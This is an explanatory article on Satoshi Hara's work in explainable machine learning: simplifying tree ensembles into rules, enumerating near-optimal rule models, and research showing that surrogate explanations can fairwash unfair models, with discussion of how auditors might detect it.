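# Satoshi Hara's research on explainable machine learning and fairwashing, 2016 to 2024

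## Who is Satoshi Hara, and what problem does the research address?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs. Satoshi Hara is a Japanese researcher in this field and, since May 2024, a professor at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. Some of Hara's papers present methods for turning a complicated model into a handful of rules that a person can read. In others, Hara, the computer scientist Ulrich Aïvodji and several colleagues showed that explanations like these can make an unfair model look fair.

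Both lines of work start from the same difficulty. Vernon's *Partially Explainable Machine Learning* notes that the most powerful learning algorithms tend to produce models that people cannot easily follow. But users of those models still want reasons. In *AI判断の根拠を説明するXAIを使いこなす*, the foreword to a Japanese computing magazine's special feature on XAI, Sode and Sasaki (2022) list what users want to know: whether a result that looks right is right, why the model arrived at it, and whether there was another answer.

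### One loan decision

Home loans are a common example. The electronics company Hitachi used them in its customer magazine to introduce an add-on that explains a model's predictions. According to Hitachi's *AI判断の根拠を説明する日立の「XAI」* (2020), a bank that screens applicants with AI has to prove that its judgements are fair, and companies hesitate to use AI for decisions that affect life or property when they can't see the reasons for its judgements.

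Suppose a bank trains a random forest of five hundred trees on the records of past borrowers. A random forest is a tree ensemble, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about factors such as income, debts and employment, and the model's output is the majority result. The bank refuses an applicant, who asks why. The bank could print out all five hundred trees, but that would not help the applicant or the loan officer understand the decision.

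For both of them the forest is a black-box model, meaning that its inner workings are hidden from, or too complex for, the person judging it. Guidotti (2025) includes both parts of that definition in *Explainability*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa. Disclosure helps if the bank is keeping the forest secret, but it does very little if the forest is simply too big. In *制御の根拠を明示できるXAIの取り組み*, Mariyama, Yokosuka and Hokari (2022), three engineers at Mitsubishi Electric, describe the problem of size in AI generally. They write that AI's calculations are all explicit formulas that anyone could trace number by number, but there are so many parameters that in practice nobody can connect the numbers to the result.

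The bank has two options. It can replace the forest with a model designed to be readable, such as a rule list. This is a sequence of if-then-else rules in which the first matching rule decides. A short list might be: if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse; otherwise, if debt repayments take more than 40% of income, refuse; otherwise, lend. Anyone can check a decision against these rules by hand. The model may be less accurate, since simple models are generally less powerful, though how much accuracy the bank would lose depends on its data.

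Or the bank can keep the forest and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's decisions produced after training. Yoshikawa (2023), in *解釈可能な機械学習*, a tutorial on interpretable machine learning, treats post-hoc explainers and self-explaining models as separate topics. A common form of post-hoc explanation for image classifiers is a heat map that colours the parts of the picture that counted most. Suenaga (2022), in *機械学習による動画像分類器の判断根拠を可視化する手法*, explains why such explanations are useful. A classifier may answer "dog" because it detected the dog, or because many of the dogs in its training pictures stood against a green background, and a user cannot tell which from the answer alone.

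The form of explanation that matters most for Hara's work is the surrogate model, a simple, readable model built to imitate a black-box model and offered as its explanation. To build one for the forest, the bank takes a set of applications and records the forest's answer to each. It then trains a rule list to reproduce those answers, without using data on who actually repaid. The bank doesn't need access to the trees themselves, as long as it can submit applications and see the results. In *Approximate Inverse Model Explanation(AIME)の概要とその展開*, Nakanishi (2024) similarly distinguishes explanation methods tied to a particular type of model from methods that use another model to derive the explanation.

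How good is the imitation? The usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same answer as the black-box model. Write *b* for the black box, *s* for the surrogate and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the applications used in the check. Then

fidelity = (number of applications *x*ᵢ for which *s*(*x*ᵢ) = *b*(*x*ᵢ)) ÷ *n*

If the rule list and the forest agree on 940 of 1,000 applications, fidelity is 94%. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model's predictions with what really happened. If the forest rejects applicants who would have repaid, a surrogate with perfect fidelity rejects the same applicants.

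Fidelity has two limitations that matter in the work on fairness. First, it is an average, so it does not show where the models disagree. If all 60 disagreements fall among the 100 applicants from one district, fidelity for that district is 40%, while overall fidelity is still 94%. Second, two models can give the same answers for different reasons. The forest might rely heavily on postcode and the rule list on income. As long as poor districts and low incomes go together in the data, the answers will mostly match, but the rule list will give the applicant a reason the forest did not use.

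The rule list in this example is a global explanation, meant to cover every application. A refused applicant mostly cares about a single decision and needs a local explanation, which a surrogate can also provide. The bank generates or collects applications similar to the applicant's, fits a small model to the forest's predictions on those alone, and measures fidelity in the same neighbourhood. This is often easier, because a forest that is very complicated overall may behave simply among similar cases. But the explanation holds only for those cases, so a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats women or immigrants learns almost nothing from it.

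What counts as a useful explanation also depends on who is asking. Mitsubishi's engineers discuss SHAP, a popular method that marks the inputs that contributed most to an output. In their example, a system mistakes person A for person D, and SHAP traces the mistake to the clothes. An AI engineer can respond by collecting more pictures of the same people in different outfits, and a doctor can use the same kind of marking to check a reading of a scan, but an ordinary user gets little from it. Mariyama and colleagues add that no uniform measure of explainability exists.

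### How Hara frames the problem

Hara describes the problem as one of trust in *機械学習モデルとユーザのコミュニケーション*, the final report on a project about communication between models and users. Models make mistakes, and when the model is a black box, users can't see why a mistake happened or how to correct it. They come to suspect that the model's criteria are wrong altogether. Hara proposes communication in both directions, in which users receive an explanation alongside the prediction and can intervene to correct the model.

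An earlier version of the idea appears in a Japanese summary that Hara wrote with Masakazu Ishihata of the telecommunications company NTT. Engineers usually define the best model as the solution to an optimisation problem. Hara and Ishihata (2018) point out in *Approximate and Exact Enumeration of Rule Models* that such a model may still conflict with the user's intuition, and then the user cannot comfortably rely on it. They proposed listing many good rule models and letting the user choose.

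By 2022 the emphasis had moved to whether explanations themselves deserve trust, the subject of Hara's invited talk at that year's conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). According to the abstract of *Explanation in Machine Learning and Its Reliability* (Hara, 2022), research on explaining models had grown quickly, and recent work had exposed problems with the reliability of the explanations. These problems complicate the aim of relieving users' distrust. If the model is unfair, the distrust is justified, and an explanation that removes it does harm. This is the subject of Hara and Aïvodji's papers on fairwashing, which means promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values such as fairness.

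### Career and funding

Hara studied at Waseda University and the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and then at Osaka University's graduate school of engineering from 2010 to 2013. Hara then worked at IBM Research Tokyo for three years, until March 2016, and briefly at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute. In September 2017 Hara returned to Osaka University as an assistant professor at its Institute of Scientific and Industrial Research, became an associate professor in April 2020, and left for the University of Electro-Communications in spring 2024. These dates come from the University of Electro-Communications' researcher profile, *Hara Satoshi*.

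Satoshi Hara worked on other problems before turning to explanation. ML Anthology's bibliography, *Hara, Satoshi*, lists 23 machine-learning papers from 2011 to 2025. The first two, from 2011 and 2015, are about finding shared structure in statistical models and locating anomalies. Hara began publishing on presenting users with several good models instead of one in 2017, and the first fairwashing paper followed in 2019. Hara also kept publishing on other topics, including a 2019 paper on recovering microscope images.

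Public money has paid for much of the work on explanation. Hara has led four projects since 2018, three under KAKENHI, Japan's system of competitive research grants, and one under PRESTO, a Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) programme for individual researchers.

| Period | Programme | Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 – March 2021 | KAKENHI, early-career | A Unified Approach for Explaining Deep Neural Networks |
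| April 2020 – March 2024 | KAKENHI, early-career | Explanation-guided Machine Learning Model Development |
| December 2020 – March 2024 | PRESTO | Communication between machine-learning models and users |
| April 2023 – March 2028 | KAKENHI, category B | Active Evaluation of Machine Learning Models |

Under the second of these grants, *Explanation-guided Machine Learning Model Development*, Hara set out to use XAI to advise developers on how to build better models. NII's grants database entry, *Hara Satoshi*, lists the 2019 fairwashing paper under the first KAKENHI grant and the 2021 fairwashing paper under the second, so grants for making models explainable also paid for research on how explanations mislead. The PRESTO report also lists the 2021 fairwashing paper and another paper from that year, on explaining a prediction by showing similar examples, so adding up results project by project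 would count both papers twice.

NII also lists four KAKENHI projects in which Hara was a member but not the leader, though membership does not show how much of the work was Hara's. One used machine learning to study elderly hospital patients with several diseases. Another concerns heat and fluid flow in nuclear engineering. In both fields, a specialist has to be able to check a model's output.

JST's evaluators called the PRESTO research extremely original, and in *研究課題別事後評価結果* they look forward to Hara's further work as a leading authority on the reliability of machine learning. JST had chosen to fund the project, so its praise deserves some discount. Hara was more reserved, and reported that the correction half of the plan had not produced a general method. Hara also reported that no students wanted the research assistant jobs included in the plan, and that the pandemic put an end to most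 of the planned conference trips and visits abroad.

Hara shared two awards in this period for talks at meetings in Japan, neither for the fairwashing papers. In 2022, he and Yuichi Yoshida of NII won the best presentation prize at IBIS, a national workshop on machine learning, for work on making decision trees more stable. In 2023, his talk with Yoshida and Takeuchi of Kyoto University on stabilising a method of grouping data won an excellence award at the JSAI conference.

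### Hara among Japanese XAI researchers

Hara's co-authorships are the best available evidence of his place in the field. Hiromi Arai of RIKEN, a large public research institute, co-wrote both fairwashing papers with him. Arai and Hara published another paper on fairness in 2025 with Daisuke Hatano, who led a KAKENHI project at RIKEN that Hara joined. Takuya Takagi of the computer company Fujitsu has written with Hara since 2022, and Takagi's colleague Kentaro Kanamori joined them for a 2025 paper on advising people how to get a better decision from a model. Hara also had a joint project with Hitachi's research laboratory, according to the PRESTO report.

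Hara is also a committee member of IBISML, a Japanese research group on machine learning, and helped organise a session on trustworthy AI there. The invitation to speak at JSAI in 2022 is weaker evidence of standing than it looks, because two of the session's three organisers were already Hara's co-authors. One was Arai, and the other was Kazuto Fukuchi of the University of Tsukuba, who had written a 2020 paper with Hara on faking fairness. The invitation shows that Hara belongs to a small group working on the same questions.

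Citation counts cannot settle the matter because other researchers share the name. Rankless' automatically compiled profile, *Satoshi Hara*, includes both machine learning and ear surgery, so it has almost certainly merged at least two people.

Several other Japanese groups work on explanation, often with different goals. Yuya Yoshikawa, of the STAIR laboratory at Chiba Institute of Technology, has done much of the public teaching. STAIR lists tutorials at a data-engineering forum in 2022 and at the JSAI conference in 2023. Yoshikawa and Tomoharu Iwata address the fidelity problem by training the predictive model itself, rather than a surrogate, so that post-hoc explanations will match its behaviour more closely, as STAIR's *研究成果* describes. Takafumi Nakanishi at Musashino University has developed a different type of explanation method, and Kohei Suenaga's group at Kyoto University works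 on improving heat maps for images and video.

Company researchers tend to begin with a particular user. Mitsubishi's engineers wanted office workers to accept an AI that runs the air conditioning, so they built it around a physical simulation of the room and designed a screen that gives reasons one at a time. The first message might be that the unit is working harder because the room is about to warm up. The user can press a button to learn that more people will arrive in nine minutes, and press again to ask why. The designers chose not to show the full chain of reasons at once because, they argue, it would overload newcomers and annoy regular users.

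Fujitsu is interested in what a person should do next. In the loan example, the method would tell the refused applicant which changes would lead to approval. Kanamori began this work as a master's student and continued it in a two-month internship at Fujitsu, and the resulting paper won a JSAI best paper award. Kanamori (2025) recalls in *Target! User-friendly yet mathematically grounded AI* that the technique was too slow when a Fujitsu business division tried it on real problems such as factory yields. In March 2024, the company released a reworked version that also analyses cause and effect, so that its advice on one factor does not damage another.

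## How can a complex model be turned into a few readable rules?

The bank in the loan example has a forest of five hundred trees that nobody can read. Hara's early work on explanation gives it two options: reduce the forest to a handful of rules, or set the forest aside and choose a simple model it trusts from a ranked list.

### Simplifying a forest

Hara developed the first remedy with Kohei Hayashi of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. They presented a short version, *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable* (2016), at a workshop. They then rebuilt much of the method for a longer paper with the same main title (2017), which appeared in 2018 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

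A single decision tree is readable because each path from top to bottom is one rule. The tree divides possible applicants into regions and gives everyone in a region the same answer. In a forest, an applicant lands in one region of every tree, and the answer depends on the combination. The forest's own regions are therefore the overlaps between the trees' regions, and there can be very many of them. Suppose five trees contain about a dozen questions each, and together they use 31 cut-off points on income and 31 on debts. That makes 32 income bands and 32 debt bands, or up to 1,024 regions. In an example from Hara and Hayashi with two inputs, five trees produced around 1,000 regions.

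Many of these regions are redundant, because neighbours often get almost the same prediction. The task is to replace them with a few large ones. But a region can have any position and size, so a computer can't try all the possibilities. Hara and Hayashi instead describe regions with numbers that an algorithm can adjust gradually.

Three of the forest's questions are whether income is above 3 million yen, whether it is above 5 million, and whether debt repayments take more than 40% of income. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, an applicant with small debts has the answers (1, 0, 0) on an income of 4 million and (1, 1, 0) on an income of 6 million. These are two separate regions. To merge them, Hara and Hayashi allow each entry to be a probability instead of 0 or 1. The merged region might be (1, 0.6, 0), meaning that everyone in it earns more than 3 million, 60% earn more than 5 million, and nobody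 spends more than 40% of income on repayments. The 5 million cut-off now falls inside the region, so it drops out of the rule, which becomes "income above 3 million and repayments of at most 40%".

In general, if region *k* has entries η₁ to η_L for the forest's *L* questions, the probability that a member gives the answers *s*₁ to *s*_L is

*p*(*s* | *k*) = ∏ η_ℓ^(*s*_ℓ) × (1 − η_ℓ)^(1 − *s*_ℓ)

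For the merged region, this gives 0.6 for the answers 1, 1, 0 and 0.4 for 1, 0, 0. It gives zero for anyone who earns 3 million or less.

The algorithm starts with ten regions and random entries. It then alternates between estimating how likely each record is to belong to each region and resetting each region's entries and output to the weighted average of its records. It uses Bayesian model selection to determine how many regions to keep. This scores a model by how well it fits the data, averaged over all its possible settings, so extra regions lower the score unless they improve the fit enough.

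Hara and Hayashi can't compute that score exactly, so they maximise an approximation. Its penalty multiplies each record's weight in a region by exp(−ω/(*n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of records the region currently holds and ω is roughly half the number of questions. With 100 questions, ω is about 50, so a region holding 499 records gets a factor of 0.90, while a region holding 9 gets 0.007. Small regions lose their records to bigger ones, shrink further, and disappear. Hara and Hayashi run the procedure from 20 random starts and keep the version with the lowest training error.

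### Do the rules describe the forest or the data?

The 2016 version produces a surrogate model, as in the loan example, because it fits four regions to the ensemble's outputs. The later version fits its regions to the recorded outcomes in the training data and uses the forest only for its questions.

The formulas in the longer paper and the method's software, *defragTrees*, both show this. According to the software's README, the user supplies the data, an array of outputs and the ensemble's cut-off points. The README's examples simplify three different ensembles, and several rule values come out identical to six decimal places, including 0.991090 and 0.997496. Rules fitted to each ensemble's own predictions would almost certainly differ a little.

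So it is risky to call the resulting rules an explanation of the forest. Suppose the forest refuses applicants from one district who would have repaid. Rules fitted to repayment records may well approve them, which would be sensible lending but would mislead the bank about how its forest treats those applicants.

Hara and Hayashi say their goal is to approximate the ensemble, and they treat low test error as evidence that the rules explain it adequately. But test error measures accuracy, and they report no fidelity score. If there are two possible answers and the forest and the rules are each wrong on 10% of cases, their mistakes could be identical or completely different, so the rules could agree with the forest on anywhere from 80% to 100% of cases. An easy fix is to give the software the forest's predictions in place of the recorded outcomes and then measure fidelity directly.

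Other methods have the same weakness. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve ways of making a forest readable. One of them, inTrees, takes its rules from paths in the forest's trees but calculates the rules' predictions from observed outcomes, so they may differ from the forest's predictions. The paper adds that even high fidelity is not enough, for the same reason as in the earlier example of postcode and income. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) lists Hara and Hayashi's method among those that approximate a forest's predictions. That description fits the aim of the 2017 paper better than its procedure.

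### How the method compares

Hara and Hayashi tested the later version on forests of 100 trees, using six datasets. Two were artificial, two covered particle physics, one covered spam email, and one covered the energy use of buildings. Their method produced three to ten rules. inTrees and Node Harvest, a method that averages many overlapping rules, tended to produce around 30 to 100. Born Again Trees, which grows a single tree to imitate the forest, sometimes produced more than 100.

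The short lists were less accurate. inTrees and Born Again Trees tended to have the lowest test errors, though Hara and Hayashi's method usually beat a small decision tree with only four rules. The experimenters also set the upper limit of ten, since they started the algorithm with ten regions and it can only remove them.

Hara and Hayashi also counted how many rules applied to each test case. The average ranged from 1 to 2.5 for their method, 3.3 to 6.3 for inTrees, and 3.5 to 17.9 for Node Harvest. They object to overlap because a reader can't tell which rule to trust when two disagree. This is a problem for Node Harvest, where every matching rule contributes to the answer. It matters less for inTrees, which Mairhöfer and colleagues describe as checking its rules in a fixed order and using the first match.

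The building data give the clearest example. They cover 768 simulated buildings with eight features, and the task is to predict the heating load. Hara and Hayashi's method needed four rules, which use only height and wall area:

| | Smaller wall area | Larger wall area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height under 5.25 | 12.33 | 14.39 |
| Height 5.25 or more | 28.17 | 37.38 |

Born Again Trees needed 66 rules for the same task, inTrees needed 23, and Node Harvest needed 10. The four-rule version is easy to read, and it makes sense that big buildings need more heating. Hara and Hayashi infer from this that the forest learned something intuitive. This inference is weaker than it seems, because the four numbers are averages of the heating loads in the data. They would look just as sensible if the forest had learned something odd, as long as it used similar cut-offs.

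The 2016 version produced different rules for the same dataset. It simplified another type of ensemble and divided the buildings mainly by how compact they are. Its four rules were easy to read but much less accurate than the full ensemble, with a test error of 20.19 against 0.22.

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes two newer methods, both from 2023: FIRE, which selects rules more efficiently, and ForestPrune, which cuts whole layers off the trees. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested their twelve methods on simulations and on 67 real and benchmark datasets. They found no overall winner, though inTrees did best on the classification benchmarks. Hara and Hayashi's method was not in the comparison, which was limited to methods with software in R.

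### Listing many good models

A simplified forest still gives the user only one set of rules. Hara has also worked on model enumeration, which lists many models in order of quality so that the user can choose among them.

This work began with the Lasso, a standard way of fitting a linear model that sets most coefficients to zero and so selects a few relevant features. People often assume the selected features are the ones that matter. Hara and Maehara (2017), in *Enumerate Lasso Solutions for Feature Selection*, showed that this assumption can lead people to miss many alternatives. In one test, they looked for words that separate newsgroup posts about IBM-type PCs from posts about Macs. The best model used 39 of 11,648 words. The next 49 models swapped some of these for other relevant words, such as "drive" for "bios", and their test error was at most 4% higher in relative terms. In a study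 of gene data for a flowering plant, the 34th model had a lower test error than the best-scoring one and used 39 features instead of 45.

In 2018, Hara and Ishihata extended the method to rule lists and rule sets. A rule set has the form "if A or B, then yes", so the order of its rules doesn't matter. They score a rule list by its accuracy on the training data minus a penalty for each rule. In their main experiment, the penalty was 0.015, so an extra rule had to raise accuracy by at least 1.5 percentage points to be worth including.

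The algorithm needs a solver that finds the best model for any given set of allowed conditions. It runs the solver once and outputs the result. It then forbids that model's conditions one at a time, solves again each time, and adds the new models to a queue. Next, it outputs the best model in the queue, forbids that model's conditions in the same way, and repeats the process.

Suppose the bank has three possible conditions: a missed payment (M), high debts (D) and a new job (J). The scores here are invented.

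| Output | Allowed conditions | Best list uses | Score | Sets to solve next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | M, D, J | M, D | 0.80 | {D, J} and {M, J} |
| 2 | M, J | M, J | 0.78 | {M} |
| 3 | M | M | 0.77 | – |
| 4 | D, J | D, J | 0.74 | {J} and {D} |
| 5 | D | D | 0.72 | – |
| 6 | J | J | 0.65 | the empty set |
| 7 | none | no conditions | 0.60 | – |

After the first output, the queue holds the best list for {M, J}, which scores 0.78, and the best for {D, J}, which scores 0.74. The algorithm outputs the higher-scoring list. Banning M from {M, J} would leave only J, but the algorithm skips that step because it will reach J through {D, J}. The order is correct because a ban cannot raise the best achievable score, so no later list can score higher than the one being output. If the solver is approximate, the order is too, and Hara and Ishihata prove a limit on how far off it can be.

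The algorithm returns only the highest-scoring list for each set of allowed conditions, so one list is missing from the table. Suppose the best list that uses all three conditions scores 0.79, which would put it second. It never appears, because the list with M and D is also allowed whenever all three conditions are, and that list scores higher.

Hara and Ishihata tried the method on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal histories used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The algorithm stopped after finding 40 rule lists because it had nothing left to solve. The length penalty probably explains why it ran out. Once the search has banned the few strong conditions, none of the others improves accuracy by the 1.5 points needed to offset the penalty, so the best remaining list predicts "no" for everyone. The first few lists were about as accurate on new data as the best one.

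On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, four different rule sets achieved a perfect score of 1. The score is the share of poisonous mushrooms in the training data that match at least one rule, and it ignores edible mushrooms that match by mistake. Hara and Ishihata limited such mistakes by allowing only conditions that pointed to poisonous mushrooms more than 90% of the time. Someone who saw only one of the four sets would not know that three others covered the poisonous mushrooms equally well.

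### From 40 lists to 23,354

The Rashomon set consists of the models that perform almost as well as the best one on the same data. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If *L*(*h*) is the error of model *h* and *h*₀ is the best model, the set contains every *h* for which *L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*₀) + ε, where ε is the extra error allowed. Aïvodji, Hara and colleagues later used such sets to measure the risk of fairwashing.

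In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) presented CorelsEnum, an algorithm that finds the whole set of good models for short rule lists. On the COMPAS dataset, it found 23,354 lists in under 18 minutes, while their own version of Hara and Ishihata's method found 40 in 100 minutes.

The two methods differ in which lists they keep, as well as in speed. CorelsEnum builds lists one rule at a time and keeps every list whose error is within the limit. It abandons a partial list only when no ending could bring the error within that limit. Hara and Ishihata's older method keeps at most one list for each combination of conditions. A single pair of conditions allows 16 different lists, since there are two possible orders and eight ways to assign "yes" and "no" to the two rules and the final "otherwise". Mata and colleagues used 64 conditions and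 at most two per list, which makes 2,081 combinations, so the older method could not have returned more than 2,081 lists, however long it ran.

Mata and colleagues say the older method stopped at 40 because it ran out of time, whereas Hara and Ishihata say their search was complete at 40. Both statements may be true because the two experiments used different sets of conditions, but the identical number is odd.

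Most of the 23,354 lists are also too inaccurate to be useful. The best list is wrong on 34.8% of the training data, and a list that always answers "no" is wrong on 44.8%. The full count includes lists with error up to 15 percentage points above the best list's, so some are worse than always answering "no". If the limit is 9 points, the count falls to 5,679.

Even with a tolerance of one point, which gives a much smaller set, replacing the best list with another can change the prediction for 11% of people. 29% of people would get a different prediction from at least one list in the set, so their outcome depends on which of several nearly equal models someone happened to choose.

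Since 2022 much of the progress has been on decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) lists trees from best to worst and lets the user stop at any point, much as Hara and Ishihata did for rules. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster algorithm, PRAXIS, that is not guaranteed to find every tree. It quickly estimates how good a tree could be after each possible question and drops the question if the estimate is too poor. On the COMPAS dataset, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds and SORTeD took 7.23. Where the full set of trees was known, PRAXIS found more than 98% of it on average.

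Earlier methods needed yes-or-no inputs, so someone had to choose cut-offs for quantities like income in advance. In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) presented the first exact method for trees that works with continuous values, and found that coarse cut-offs can miss many good trees and important features. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) found no existing method for falling rule lists, in which each rule marks a lower risk than the one before, so they built one for comparison.

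### Which model should the user choose?

Hara and Ishihata ended their 2018 paper with this question and admitted that checking every model would be too exhausting. At a minute each, checking 23,354 rule lists would take almost 400 hours. Hara and Maehara had faced the same difficulty a year earlier. They proved that under certain conditions their list of models will include one with the truly relevant features, but their method can't identify which one.

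One option is to show fewer models. Real datasets often have too many near-optimal Lasso solutions to list, so in *Convex Hull Approximation of Nearly Optimal Lasso Solutions* (2018), Hara and Maehara look for a few that differ from one another. Users have less to read, but the model that suits a particular user may not be among those shown.

Heile and colleagues suggest having a computer search the whole set for the model that does best on a further criterion, such as fairness. This works well if the user can write the criterion down. But they also recommend these sets for users who can't specify all their goals in advance, and those users still have to read the models themselves. Hara and Maehara's 2017 paper and Hara and Ishihata's paper include no test of whether people choose better from a list than by accepting the top model.

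## Can an explanation make an unfair model look fair?

A long list of nearly equal models gives both honest users and dishonest companies a choice. If many rule lists imitate the bank's forest about equally well, some of them may treat men and women more equally than the forest does. The bank could give one of those to an auditor as its explanation of the forest.

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines rationalization as explaining an unfair model by a surrogate that is fairer than the model itself. This is one way of fairwashing, and Hara and his five co-authors wrote the paper as a warning because they were worried about a loophole in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required companies to explain automated decisions that significantly affect people, but it did not say precisely what a valid explanation was. A dishonest company could therefore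 pick whichever explanation made its model look best.

### Measuring unfairness

The 2019 paper measures unfairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable decision:

gap = | P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B) |

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank, 700 from a majority group and 300 from a minority. The forest approves 490 of the majority (70%) and 150 of the minority (50%), a gap of 20 percentage points.

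A demographic parity gap does not prove that the bank discriminates, because the groups may differ in income or debts. Other measures compare the groups' approval rates among people with the same real outcome. Equal opportunity does this for applicants who would repay, predictive equality does it for applicants who would not, and equalized odds combines the two. But a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so an auditor of real loan decisions can rarely calculate these measures. The auditor can calculate the demographic parity gap from just the decisions and each person's group.

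In *Washing The Unwashable*, a 2022 paper on detecting fairwashing, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues note that in some situations no model can satisfy several fairness measures at once. A company could then look fair by one measure and unfair by another without manipulating anything.

### The 2019 results

Aïvodji and colleagues used two datasets. Adult Income contains US census records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other is a version of the COMPAS recidivism data. They trained a random forest on each and set aside some of the people as the suing group, meaning those whose decisions the explanation has to account for. They then searched for readable rule lists that agreed with the forest but looked fairer. These are the highest-fidelity lists with no more than half the forest's gap:

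| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Forest's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | Gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Recidivism | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The Adult Income result is much stronger than the recidivism result, where the surrogate disagrees with the forest about one person in four. An auditor with a serious standard for fidelity would probably reject that surrogate. Both gaps also depend on who is in the sample. On the separate test sets, the forests' gaps were 0.18 for income and 0.13 for recidivism.

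The surrogates also hid the role of the sensitive attribute. In the experiments, FairML, a tool that ranks a model's inputs by their influence, placed gender second in the Adult Income forest but last in the surrogate. An auditor who examined only the surrogate would have concluded that gender hardly mattered. For recidivism, race ranked fifth in the forest and thirteenth in the surrogate.

The paper also considers a single person who disputes a decision. It covers 2,634 women in the Adult Income data who received an unfavourable prediction and had a gap of more than 5 points among people similar to them. For each woman, the search found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no gap among those similar people. This test is easy to pass, because a surrogate counts as faithful here if it matches the forest on that one person. A rule list that gave everyone nearby the unfavourable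 prediction would also pass.

### Does it work more widely?

Results from one type of model and two datasets are not much evidence. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai, Gambs and Hara, 2021) used four datasets, four types of black-box model and the four fairness measures described above, and repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data.

The table lists the fidelity that logistic regression surrogates (weighted scoring formulas) kept while showing less than half of the black box's unfairness. The gaps are for demographic parity, and the fidelity figures hold for all four measures.

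| Dataset | Groups compared | Black boxes' gap | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | Women and men | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Bank Marketing | Ages 30–60 and all others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | African-American and white offenders | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Default Credit | Women and men | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

Default Credit, which covers Taiwanese credit card users, is a weak test because the black boxes were already nearly fair by this measure, with a gap of only a point or two to conceal. COMPAS had the biggest gap and the lowest fidelity. Adult Income is the most worrying case because the gap was substantial and fidelity stayed high. The fairwashed surrogates were only slightly less faithful than surrogates trained without a fairness constraint, so an auditor could not identify them by low fidelity.

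The two papers draw different conclusions about whether an explanation also fits people it wasn't made for. In 2019, preliminary experiments showed slightly lower fidelity outside the suing group. Aïvodji and colleagues took this to mean that the explanation was tailored to that group and might fail if others joined the complaint. If so, auditors could have tested an explanation simply by checking whether it still fit a second group they had kept secret.

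In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues ran this test and found that the explanations mostly carried over, with similar fidelity and unfairness for people outside the suing group. They conclude that a secret second group would expose some of the manipulated explanations but miss most of them. The measurements in the two papers may be similar, since the drop in 2019 was also small, but the researchers changed their view of whether an auditor could use that drop.

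The explanations often fit other models too. In one Adult Income test, a surrogate made for a neural network matched its predictions for 95% of people, and those of three other types of model for 93% to 95%. All four models had learned from the same data and were about equally accurate, so they probably agreed on most people. Still, a company that updates its model could often keep using an old, misleading explanation.

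The authors acknowledge that they studied only yes-or-no decisions and two groups at a time. They used fidelity because it is popular, though they know researchers criticise it as a measure of quality. They also accept that a dishonest company could use their work, but judge that greater awareness and better detection outweigh this risk. In related papers, Hara and co-authors showed that a carefully biased sample of data can also make a model look fair and can mislead SHAP.

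### How much can a high fidelity score hide?

The real model could be unfair even if an auditor sees a surrogate with 94% fidelity and no gap. The calculation below shows how unfair it could be. It is not from either paper, but it follows from the definitions of fidelity and the gap.

Each disagreement between the surrogate and the black box changes one group's approval rate. It changes the rate more in a small group than in a large one, so the worst case puts every disagreement in the smaller group. If *F* is fidelity and *p* is the smaller group's share of all applicants, then

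| reported gap − true gap | ≤ (1 − *F*) ÷ *p*

For the bank, this is 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.20, or 20 points, which equals the true gap. A surrogate could copy the forest's decisions on all 700 majority applicants and approve 60 more minority applicants than the forest does. Both groups would then have a 70% approval rate, and the auditor would see 94% fidelity and a gap of zero.

The auditor needs fidelity above 94% to rule out a reported gap of zero, and above 97% to rule out a reported gap of 10 points, half the true one. These thresholds are higher when the minority is smaller. If the minority were only 10% of applicants, the auditor would need fidelity above 98% to rule out even a reported gap of zero.

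The bound is tightest when the two groups are the same size, but even then it gives little protection at the fidelity levels in the 2019 paper. With 90.8% fidelity, the gap could shift by 18 points in the worst case, which is more than the forest's entire 13-point gap on Adult Income. The actual shift there was about 7 points. Errors that aren't chosen to hide unfairness fall in both groups and partly cancel out, though the fidelity score alone isn't enough to confirm that they did.

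High fidelity is also easy to achieve when one answer is rare. If the forest approved only 6% of applicants, a surrogate that refused everyone would have 94% fidelity and no gap. So an auditor should compare a surrogate's fidelity with that of a rule that always gives the most common answer.

### What can an auditor do?

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a chosen level of fidelity, which form a Rashomon set of explanations. If all of them have a gap close to the black box's, the company can't choose one that looks fairer. If some have a gap near zero, the auditor can learn very little from a small reported gap. In their tests the range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits the other results. The range measures how easily a company could mislead an auditor, but it can't be used to determine whether the company has done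 so.

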